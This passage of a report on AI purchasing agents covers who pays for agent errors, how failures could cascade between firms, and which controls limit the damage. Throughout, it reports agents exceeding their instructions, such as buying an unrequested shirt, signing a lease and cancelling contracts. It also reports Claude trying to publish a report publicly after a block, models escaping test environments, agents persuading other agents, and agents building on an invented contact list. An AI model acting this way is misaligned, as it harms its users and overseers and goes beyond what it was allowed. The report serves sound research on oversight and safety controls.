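This rule fits the box order badly because the packaging agent is the firm's own program, the agent made the error, and a company isn't an individual. Yet Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read the section as allowing customers to reverse a purchase whenever their shopping agent gave them no way to correct a mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it similarly and adds that the right applies "even if the user made the error". In the statute, however, this rule covers only errors made by the user.

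A consumer could defend the broader reading by arguing that a shopping agent belongs to the company that runs it. Mistyping an instruction to the agent would then be an error in dealing with another person's program. But the argument doesn't cover the more worrying case, where the agent misreads a clear instruction. Under this reading, the merchant would also lose a sale because of a design flaw in somebody else's product.

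Another part of section 10 does protect companies. If two parties agree on a security procedure and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. A buyer and a supplier might agree, for example, that the supplier will repeat every large order back for confirmation. But the official comment on the section limits this rule to errors in transmission, so it would not cover the packaging agent's order, which reached the supplier exactly as the agent had written it.

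### The doctrine of mistake

When section 10 doesn't apply, the Act leaves the error to other law, including the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the usual US test for a mistake by one party, from section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law. The buyer must have been wrong about a basic assumption, the mistake must have made the deal materially worse for the buyer, and the buyer must not bear the risk of the mistake. It must also be true that either the seller had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

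One example is an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent left the hotel a note mentioning the Texas conference, the hotel arguably had reason to know of the mistake. Whether the customer bears the risk is less clear. A court might decide that everyone knows these agents make mistakes and that people who use one accept that risk.

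The packaging firm could easily show that it mistook the unit and that the mistake hurt it. But the supplier's page gave the price per case, and the firm chose to let software read the page. Its best argument would be that the supplier should have questioned an order from a regular customer for ten times the usual quantity. If the firm won, it would undo only the box order, because the storage company had no reason to suspect a mistake.

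### Cases decided so far

The closest precedent is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on Quoine's trading platform. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2, the trader that had profited. The court decided whether B2C2 knew of a mistake by looking at what its programmer had known, since the program always gave the same output for the same input. That approach is hard to apply to a language model, because its developer doesn't write its individual responses.

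In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$650 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Firms should expect similar treatment when their agents misinform customers. The decision provides much less guidance on who bears the loss when a buyer's agent orders the wrong goods from an innocent seller.

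### Who pays for an unwanted purchase in late 2026

Few people would sue over a wrong purchase, so card rules matter more than contract law for most shoppers. If a user authorised an agent, banks hold the user responsible for its purchases, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* Some purchases may fall outside that authority. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) imagines an agent that is told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses the money on an unauthorised bet. He writes that nobody currently has to repay the user.

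A consumer's right to dispute a purchase also depends on the type of card. US law lets credit card holders dispute unauthorised charges and charges for goods that never arrived or didn't match the agreement. Debit card rules focus on unauthorised transfers and errors in the transfer itself. Neither set of rules clearly covers a purchase where the merchant delivered exactly what an authorised agent ordered. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, though this is an official's opinion and not yet a rule.

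Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, merchants handle deliveries and returns, and existing card protections still apply (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). The user approves every Wallet purchase, which makes it harder to claim that a charge was unauthorised. Wagman writes that the loss might fall on the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company, but finds no rule for choosing between them.

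Accurate records may not settle who bears the loss either. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order, the AI provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but it would not expressly require evidence that connects the companies' systems.

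American Express made the most generous promise in April 2026, when it announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by AI agent errors. *The next generation of commerce* (American Express, 2026) limits this protection to purchases made on US credit cards by registered agents that have sent the company a purchase intent confirmed by the customer. The customer must first try to return the goods. The protection then covers the full price and "other reasonable charges directly incurred", but may exclude vague requests, such as one for the "best" hotel.

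Kiplinger described this protection as available in November, whereas the American Express terms promised it only "in the future". If it were in force, it might well cover the boxes, provided the confirmed intent specified 1,000 boxes and not just 1,000 units. Return freight could count as a direct charge. The storage lease would be much harder to claim, because the agent signed it as a separate contract.

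### Losses beyond the purchase

All of these remedies apply to a particular transaction. A chargeback returns a payment, and the doctrine of mistake unwinds a contract. The $60,000 in lost sales involved no charge to dispute or contract to cancel. To recover it, the firm would have to show that somebody else was legally responsible for the loss.

The firm has little chance of recovering its loss from the supplier, which delivered what the agent ordered. A claim against the AI provider looks more promising, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers often disclaim responsibility in their contracts. A court might refuse to enforce a term that puts every loss on the user, though a business is less likely than a consumer to win that argument. People outside the firm may have even less recourse. For instance, a shop that couldn't get one of the 300 products may have no contract with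 anyone involved.

Wagman suggests settling liability in advance, perhaps by placing each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies without chip technology pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud. For the boxes, that might be the supplier, which changed the unit but kept the same product number, or the manager, who could have specified boxes. The firm would almost certainly still bear the largest loss, the one from the reorder level, because only its own staff could have known that 300 other products shared the setting.

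## Could one agent's error bring down many firms?

The packaging agent's mistake also hurt people outside the firm, because some shops could not get the 300 products that ran out. A shop with empty shelves may pay its own suppliers late, and those suppliers may then pay someone else late. Whether these failures die out or keep spreading depends largely on the branching ratio, β, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes.

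### How far one failure travels

If β is 0.5, one failure causes half a further failure on average, which causes a quarter of another, and so on. The expected total, counting the original failure, is:

1 + β + β² + β³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − β)

That comes to 2 failures when β is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. The formula works only when β is below 1. At 1 or above, each step adds at least as many expected failures as the one before, so the sum has no limit. Above 1, a cascade can keep growing until it runs short of firms to affect, although it may die out early by chance.

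Small changes in β, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, matter most when β is near the threshold of 1. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 to the expected total number of failures, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. Totals also vary widely around the average. In a simple model where failures happen independently, about 41% of original failures cause no others even when β is 0.9, and the average total reaches ten because a few of the rest cause dozens. Two incidents that each stayed inside one firm would therefore be weak evidence that β is low, but ten in a row would be strong evidence that it is well below 0.9.

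The value of β also depends on what counts as a failure. A wrong price can pass through a hundred firms' records without putting any of those firms out of business. The box order led to $58,000 of new spending and $60,000 of lost sales, which most manufacturers would survive. An error can bring down other firms only if it causes losses that are large compared with their cash or stops them from operating.

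### More kinds of action mean more routes

A trading program harms other firms mainly by moving prices or by ruining its owner. A general agent can also pay suppliers late, cancel contracts, send false information and change software that others use. If these routes lead to different firms, their contributions to β add up. The numbers here are invented:

| Route from a failing firm to others | Further failures caused, on average |
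|---|---|
| Late or missing payments | 0.4 |
| Cancelled contracts | 0.3 |
| False information | 0.3 |
| Faulty shared software | 0.3 |
| All four | 1.3 |

If late payments were the only route, one failure would lead to fewer than two in total. With all four routes open, β is above 1, even though no route looks dangerous on its own.

Closing one route may not be enough. If regulators stopped all the harm from late payments, β would fall to 0.9, which still means ten failures on average. If they closed any other route instead, β would be exactly 1. Closing a route could also lower β less than the table indicates, because a blocked agent may switch to another kind of action. However, adding up the routes overstates β when they lead to the same firms, because a firm can fail only once.

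### Technical links and persuasive messages

Nagaraj and Lee model a failure that spreads between agents through two channels. One consists of technical links, such as shared credentials and tools. The other consists of messages, in which one agent persuades another to take a harmful action with its own legitimate permissions. If each agent has c technical links on average, and a failure crosses each with probability q, that channel contributes c × q. If each agent can also message c′ others, and persuades each with probability p, the total is:

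β = cq + c′p

For example, eight technical links, each with a 10% chance of transmission, contribute 0.8 to β, and 20 possible recipients, each with a 2% chance of persuasion, contribute 0.4. Each channel is below the threshold alone, but together they raise β to 1.2. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 4,000 agents, a large outbreak reached 31% of them when β was 1.2. It reached 64% when the message channel contributed 0.8 and β was 1.6.

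A large outbreak reaches a share S of agents, where S is the positive solution of S = 1 − e^(−βS). S is also the probability that an error at a randomly chosen agent starts a large outbreak. When β is 1.2, S is about 31%, so about 69% of errors stay small.

A security team that checked only the technical links would find 0.8 and might conclude the system was safe. The team's usual remedies, such as separating networks and narrowing credentials, don't make agents harder to persuade. Dividing agents into isolated groups can work well if it blocks both channels. When β is 2, a single error can reach about 80% of an undivided population but only 5% of one divided into 16 groups. If messages still cross between the groups and c′p is above 1, the number of groups no longer limits the outbreak.

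The result depends on what a persuaded agent does next. Nagaraj and Lee assume that it spreads the failure through both channels, like an agent with a technical fault. If it could spread the failure only through messages, a large outbreak would require one channel to exceed 1 by itself. With 0.8 and 0.4, an error that began as a technical fault would cause about eight failures on average and die out. They think persuaded agents that share a workspace usually do spread both kinds of failure, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents read. That seems plausible for a false catalogue entry but less so for a single mistaken payment.

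All these numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee modeled agents, not firms. One firm may run hundreds of agents, so an outbreak among 31% of agents could affect a handful of large companies or thousands of small ones.

### A fault that every agent shares

Many firms can also fail together without an error spreading from one to another. If their agents run on the same language model and an update makes it misread prices, they may all order the wrong quantity on the same morning. Reducing β would not help, because each firm's error comes directly from the model.

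A large group of agents normally protects its owners from bad luck, because unrelated mistakes average out. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a large group gives no such protection against a shared fault. In their example, each agent's own mistakes cause an average loss of 0.15 units per period. A shared fault adds a loss of 1 unit to every agent in 3% of periods, which raises the average loss to 0.18 units.

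To measure the risk, they take the average loss in the worst 5% of periods. With enough agents, the independent mistakes almost cancel out, so those worst periods include every period with the shared fault. The fault is present in three-fifths of them, which gives:

0.15 + (0.03 ÷ 0.05) × 1 = 0.75

A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Adding more agents would not lower this figure, whereas without the shared fault it would approach 0.15.

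The size of the effect depends on how many agents the fault harms. If it harmed only one in ten, the same calculation would give 0.21. Agents on the same model have different instructions, tools and checks, so one flaw may not cause the same mistake in all of them. But the remaining risk would not shrink as firms added agents.

Using a different model at each firm would reduce this risk, but might not remove every source of shared failure. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that have no model in common but imitate each other more during a crisis. In their example, the average loss is 0.173, but the loss in the worst 5% of periods is 0.292, purely because imitation rises and falls everywhere at once. They conjecture that agents imitate each other more under stress, but no experiment has tested this.

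*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also describes dependence on a few cloud and model providers as a single point of failure, and notes that regulators' tools for protecting the whole financial system focus on human failure. According to Stein, some regulators already monitor how far critical organisations depend on a few large language models.

### When two networks depend on each other

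The branching ratio treats each failure separately, but failures can also do harm by accumulating. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer. A station or computer can work only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main cluster of its own network.

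When some power stations fail, their computers stop. Any stations that relied on them to connect to the main grid also stop, along with their own computers. Losing these computers cuts off others from the computer network, which shuts down more stations. This repeats until no more stations or computers fail.

A single network doesn't have this feedback, so it declines gradually as more of it fails. The table compares the two cases for large random networks in which each node has four links on average, using the formulas from Buldyrev and colleagues:

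| | One network | Two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random failures needed to break it up | 75% of nodes | 39% of nodes |
| Nodes still working just before that point | Almost none | 31% |

With 39% of its nodes gone, the single network would still have about 54% working. The dependent pair drops from 31% working to almost nothing after slightly more damage.

The collapse can also be hard to predict. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews simulations in which the working part of the system barely changed for many rounds and then suddenly disappeared. Someone watching the losses level off might have thought the danger was over.

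Havlin and colleagues attribute Italy's nationwide blackout of September 2003 to this kind of dependence between power and communications. Their map of the cascade is the result of running the model on the real networks, not a record of what failed that day, and it assumes that each server drew power from the nearest station.

Commerce has similar dependencies. A manufacturer needs working payments to buy packaging, and packaging to make the sales that fund its payments. But the model fits firms less well than power stations. It assumes that links are random, that each node has one partner with no substitute, that everything outside the main cluster stops, and that nobody repairs anything. A manufacturer can buy from another supplier, and a few firms cut off from a large marketplace can still trade with each other.

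Fallbacks like these affect how abruptly a network collapses. In one comparison that Havlin and colleagues describe, the collapse was abrupt when 80% of nodes depended on the other network, but gradual when only 10% did. Agents could give firms more fallbacks or fewer. An agent may find a replacement supplier within minutes, but a firm that has let go of its purchasing staff may have no fallback if the agent stops working.

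### Warnings about agent markets and payments

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, expect a large economy of agents trading with each other to emerge by default, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They warn that a crisis among agents could then spread to the rest of the economy, much as a flash crash might spread beyond the stock market.

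Tomašev and colleagues suggest building partial barriers in advance. Agents could trade in separate digital markets, perhaps with their own currency, and people could oversee its exchange for ordinary money. They accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. They add that no single company can decide how open the system is, so firms would have to coordinate.

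A partial barrier seems most useful when agents trade something digital with each other, such as computing time. Losses would stay in the special currency until somebody exchanged it. The barrier would do much less for the packaging agent, which has to get physical boxes delivered to a stockroom, because its mistaken purchase would pass through as a legitimate one.

In an April 2026 note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe worry that agents could choose the same moment or route for their payments. This could concentrate demand for cash and congest payment systems, even if every payment is correct.

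The timing of payments matters when, for example, ten firms in a ring each owe $1 million to the next. If the first firm pays, the same $1 million can travel round the ring and settle all ten debts. If every firm's agent waits to be paid before it pays, none of the debts are settled. If they all pay at once, the firms need $10 million in cash between them. Nobody has made an error in the usual sense, and a limit on the size of each payment would not help.

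Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-risk or high-value payments but add that waiting for approval can leave others short of cash. They describe possible risks without estimating their likelihood.

The Australian government report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* emphasises who could intervene. A firm can control every agent in its own system. When several firms share a platform, they can at least agree on rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents, and some failures are beyond any one organisation's control. The packaging firm is in this last position if its agent buys from suppliers it has never dealt with.

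Schneier on Security describes an openly fictional disaster in 2028. After a minor bug at one cloud provider, companies' agents move their work to other providers. Those providers' agents mistake the traffic for an attack and restrict it. Companies then switch on their own servers, and agents at power utilities respond to the extra demand with rolling blackouts. The story assumes that every organisation lets an agent take drastic action without approval, and it leaves out everything that might interrupt the sequence.

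Stein describes agents making mass withdrawals from banks or flooding emergency phone lines as possible dangers, but wrote in March 2026 that structural risks were "mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". This is compatible with the warnings, since most of them concern a future in which agents handle far more business. But it is a reason to doubt that current agents are close to causing a large cascade.

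### What slows a cascade down

Many features of ordinary commerce reduce β. Deliveries take days, and a supplier may refuse to ship $40,000 of goods to a customer with a $10,000 credit limit. Firms hold spare stock and cash. They also use different software, so one system may reject a mistake that another accepted. People catch some mistakes too, as when staff at the Stockholm café noticed that they had eggs but no stove.

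These safeguards don't have to be perfect. If each failure would otherwise cause 1.2 more, catching just over one in six of those would bring β below 1. Catching a quarter would bring it to 0.9, and catching half would bring it to 0.6, with an average total of 2.5 failures. A cascade has to get past the safeguards at every firm, which is a good reason to expect most errors to stop early.

Some evidence also suggests that language models don't automatically follow the crowd. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who put models through a trading exercise previously run with finance professionals. The models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models joined a crowd against their own information in at most 9% of decisions, while the professionals did so in about 20%. Models told to maximise profit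 began to follow others when doing so was profitable, so a firm's instructions could weaken this protection.

In the same experiment, when the researchers used red for good news and green for bad without changing the stated probabilities, about a quarter of the models' decisions became clear errors. If many agents respond to misleading presentation in the same way, using several models may not help much. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that a technical attack often fails against a different system, but a persuasive message might work on many.

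The safeguards also protect some routes better than others. When goods travel by lorry, people have days to notice an error, but a message, a stablecoin payment or a software update can reach another firm in seconds. Even the slower route may not help if a firm adopted its agent so that nobody would have to check orders. Safeguards can also fail together. A clerk who might catch a strange invoice on a normal day may miss it when 500 arrive at once.

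A cascade of wrong physical deliveries seems unlikely to bring down many firms. The more plausible danger is a shared fault or a fast digital error that reaches many firms before staff can respond. Nobody has measured β for agent commerce, so this judgement is based on how the safeguards work rather than on an estimate of the risk.

### The outages of November 2026

The incidents described earlier and the main reports on the outages of November 2026 include no documented case of an AI agent's error starting a chain of failures from one firm to another. The closest case is PocketOS, where one agent's deletion disrupted the bookings of many rental businesses. The disruption spread one step, from the supplier to its customers, and the published accounts don't describe those customers bringing down other firms.

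The November outages prompted speculation about a much larger event. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, several banks, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed superintelligence, according to *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The evidence points to more ordinary causes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said that it did not stem from "AI / agents". The government and the main companies involved said they had no evidence that the disruptions were linked. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) found that user complaints had reached their highest weekly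 level in a year, but there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team who linked the bank and NSA outages to botched software patches. AI tools had been finding security flaws so quickly that technical teams were rushing to fix them. Bank of America alone had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors on this work. If this explanation is right, the banks' outages were closer to a shared fault than to a cascade, because many institutions were rushing for the same reason at the same time.

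One of the failures spread between firms when a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions involving other banks, Walker reports. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that cascading failures are decades old, and compared them to a broken traffic light that gradually jams the surrounding streets. An agent's error could therefore spread through links between firms that existed long before agents did.

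The public record may be incomplete. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the federal board that reviews serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, so the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves. Microsoft wrote its own account of its outage, and the NSA issued only a brief statement. It would be even easier to miss an agent's part in a smaller failure spread across several firms, each of which saw only its own piece.

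## Which controls can cover many kinds of action at once?

Employees have open-ended action spaces too. A purchasing manager with an email account, a company card and a login for the stock-control software can do nearly everything the packaging agent can, and firms have long experience of managing such employees. The Australian government report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accepts much of this argument and says organisations only need to extend their existing practices to agents, not reinvent them.

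Separation of duties prevents anyone from both starting and approving a consequential action, so whoever orders the boxes cannot also approve the invoice. A signing limit caps what one employee can commit the firm to, and dual approval requires two people to agree to anything larger. These controls cover many kinds of action because they apply to a person whichever system that person uses.

### Office controls with agents in the roles

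Office controls also rely on facts about people. Two employees rarely misread a page in the same way at the same moment, they work slowly enough for a colleague to step in, and they can lose their jobs. The Australian report points out that agents work at machine speed, that one flaw can repeat across every copy, and that dismissal and liability don't deter them. The table gives a judgement of how well each control survives:

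| Control | One agent fills several roles | The agent acts in seconds | A copy of the same model does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Fails unless each role has its own credential | Works if the action has to wait for approval | Weak against a misreading that both copies share |
| Signing limit | Works if one system adds up all the agent's commitments | Works if software enforces it | Unaffected, since it needs only arithmetic |
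| Dual approval | Fails if the agent can supply both approvals | Works if the action waits, though people may rush | Weak, for the same reason as separation of duties |

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested the principle on agents that control a computer. Three models instructed to seek approval still permitted 78% of dangerous operations. Jing then divided the work among a planner that drafts an action, a gate that approves or rejects it, an executor that runs only approved actions, and an auditor that reviews the record. The gate is ordinary software that applies fixed rules, so the agent's arguments cannot change its decisions. Each approval covers one exact action and can be used only once. Under this design, the packaging agent could not use approval for 1,000 boxes to buy 1,000 cases.

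In a benchmark of 313 cases, harmful attempts succeeded 98.3% of the time with no controls, 30.8% with the roles enforced outside the model, and 7.7% once Jing added a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The full design also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The cases were computer operations such as deleting files, so they provide little evidence about contracts.

Agents can also defeat separation of duties by approving one another's requests. Project Vend's AI chief executive, a copy of the same model as the agent it supervised, was lenient. A different company's model may be a better checker, but it can still fail. The Australian report describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked for it. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents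 took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it did not exist.

### Credentials for one task and a short time

A firm can issue a credential that gives access only to the systems a task needs and expires soon afterwards. This blocks errors that spread through broad credentials and gives a blocked agent fewer other systems to try. Such a credential would have stopped the packaging agent from cancelling the maintenance contract or changing the reorder level, but not from ordering 1,000 cases.

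*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much narrower such credentials can be, using 600 invented office tasks and 15 permissions, each weighted from one to three by how dangerous it was. Limiting agents to what their department might need removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions. Adding a small language model that predicted the required permissions from each task's description raised this to 84.4%.

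However, 21% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should be precise and leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission, and no version met that standard. The 84.4% figure also slightly overstates the benefit, because it counts wrongly removed permissions as a reduction in risk. An employee can grant a missing permission, but if one task in five needs this, employees will probably start granting them without much thought.

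Agents can't be relied on to limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. An agent can also exceed its task without exceeding its permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within the permitted workspace. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the details of each action, such as the recipient and the amount, as well as the choice of tool.

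Short-lived authorisation matters because permissions change. In an example from the Australian report, a firm authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A fresh check before each commitment would have prevented this.

### Removing a dangerous action

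If a firm never wants an agent to do something, it can withhold every means of doing it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats any tool an agent can see as authority the agent already holds, and proposes hiding risky tools until a task requires them. This control needs no reviewer and works whatever the cause of the agent's mistake. Nagaraj and Lee's theorem about irreversible harm calls for this form of prevention.

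Removing an action also prevents its legitimate uses. Noyan tested bans on combinations of permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. When the tasks had no other task-level limit, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The bans added no measurable benefit when used with the model that predicted permissions.

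An agent banned from one route may take another, so the rule for what it does after a refusal matters as much as the ban. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) says that a refused agent must stop or refer the matter to someone, and may not try another tool or agent. Claude Code allows more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automatic check reviews each action, and Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed after a block. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

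In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. A reasonable compromise would be to let a purchasing agent try again within the same domain, for instance with another approved supplier, but require it to ask before it responds to an obstacle in one domain by acting in another. The packaging agent would then have had to ask before cancelling a contract to free up money. Someone would first have to define each domain's boundaries, which is hard when the agent uses a browser.

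### Limits inside limits

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested limits, each of which contains whatever gets past the one inside it. The innermost limit confines the agent's program. The next ones restrict its files, its network connections and how often it can call other services, and the outermost is a budget. The packaging agent might run in a sandbox, read only the purchasing folder, connect only to approved suppliers, make up to 200 calls an hour and spend up to $5,000.

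These layers are good at stopping retries like the accounting agent's. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets. In an experiment with paid online services, *APEX* (2026) found that a spending policy cut total cost by 27.3%. But only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the policy refused those over budget.

Enforcing a budget also requires knowing the price in advance. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that the cost of a call to a language model is known only when the call ends, so a running budget can stop the next expensive call but not the current one. Purchases are easier to budget for, since a shop normally shows the total before the buyer pays.

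Jing's results are the best evidence here for the inner layers, because adding the sandbox alone cut successful harmful attempts by about three-quarters. The main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure it for each new capability. The layers can also fail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that models from several companies escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026.

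The technical layers do not check what a message means, even when they are intact. A bad order to an approved supplier, or an email promising to buy twice as much next year, can get past every layer except perhaps the budget limit.

### One running total

Separate limits fail partly because nobody adds up what they allow. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a single ledger for all of a firm's agents. Before an action takes effect, software that the agents cannot control estimates the loss likely to remain after refunds and other recovery. If that amount would push the total over the firm's budget, the software refuses the action or refers it to a person. Otherwise, it reserves the amount in the ledger, then confirms it if the action goes ahead or releases it if the action does not.

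Mohammadi tested the idea in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the firm would tolerate up to $250,000 of unrecovered loss a day. The firm recovered 75% of a purchase's value on average, but the ledger counted 52% of each purchase's price against that limit, a loss that only one purchase in twenty would exceed. A typical $15,000 order therefore used $7,800 of the limit, which left room for 32 such orders. Together, those orders would lose $120,000 on average, a little under half of the limit.

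A price alert then made buying attractive to every agent at once:

| Number of agents | Average loss with limits on each agent and order | Average loss with the shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerated amount | About 0.48 times the tolerated amount |
| 50 | 2.4 times | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The ledger let through all the routine purchases before the alert, but only 14% of the purchases the alert prompted. Once the prompted purchases had used up the budget, routine purchases had to wait too. A firm could lose money this way if the price rise was real and buying early was sensible.

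A shared ledger limits commitments and costly retries. It also reduces the risk from an agent switching to another kind of action, because a lease and an order would draw on the same budget. But it depends on the estimate behind each charge. When the ledger charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When the alert also made purchases harder to recover, cutting the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the ledger's total still looked safe.

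If the supplier takes returns for a 15% fee, a ledger that charges for the remaining loss instead of the price might charge only $6,000 for the $40,000 box order. A firm with $10,000 left in its budget would then let the order through. That is reasonable if somebody notices the mistake while the supplier still accepts returns, but otherwise the charge is much too low.

The simulation covered only money. Mohammadi suggests keeping separate totals for losses such as data exposure, but did not test this.

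### Approval for the actions that need it

A person's approval can block any of the mechanisms of spread if the person understands the action and pays attention. Asking for approval of every action makes both less likely, so a firm has to choose which actions need it. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, sorts agents by the stakes of their actions, how easily someone can reverse those actions, and what the agents' design lets them do. It treats payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and ranks actions that could create legal liability as high-stakes. Capabilities such as lasting memory and a free choice of tools call for closer monitoring.

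Applied to the packaging agent, the stakes and reversibility might lead to this arrangement:

| Action | Stakes | Can the firm reverse it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | Low | Nothing to reverse | Allow |
| Order 20 sample boxes | Low | Mostly, by returning them | Allow, within a budget |
| Pay a $10,000 instalment | High | Only with help from the supplier or card issuer | The manager approves |
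| Sign a 12-month lease | High | Only on the other party's terms | The manager approves |
| Change the reorder level | High | The setting, but not the lost sales | The software's engineers approve |

A list of action names is not enough for this kind of sorting, since "change a setting" sounds minor and easy to undo.

Measurements from 2026 give good reason to keep the number of approvals small. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused the command, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

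The gap is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a model can be a useful checker when the danger is visible in the action itself. Still, Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic check its default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. The box order is a harder case because nothing about it looks dangerous unless the checker knows what the manager intended. Catching 89% is also not enough for the worst actions, since the figures in Nagaraj and Lee's example would require review to catch at least 98.3%.

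Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Asking a user to approve a whole plan once, such as an order for 1,000 boxes at $4,000 in total, may therefore be a better check than asking for ten approvals of its steps. Part of the difference probably comes from people's opinions about plans as well as from closer attention.

People also approve actions they understand but never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software experience supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven actions.

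Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity, after Yan adjusted for differences between actions and people. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent asked, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Not every approval was a mistake, since many people were probably glad for the agent to call the airport and confirm the flight.

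*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending the reviewer every action can be less safe than sending only some. People agreed only moderately on which of 125 actions were risky, so they also disagreed about which to send. The Australian report suggests setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and adding known errors to the queue to test how many they catch. When the queue is too long, the firm should slow the agents down or add reviewers.

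Clearer approval requests would help too. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of file misuse. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect. Most managers would stop at a request to "Reorder 300 products later than now", but could easily approve the same change written as "Set the reorder level to 40". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, so having fewer requests does not necessarily mean less supervision.

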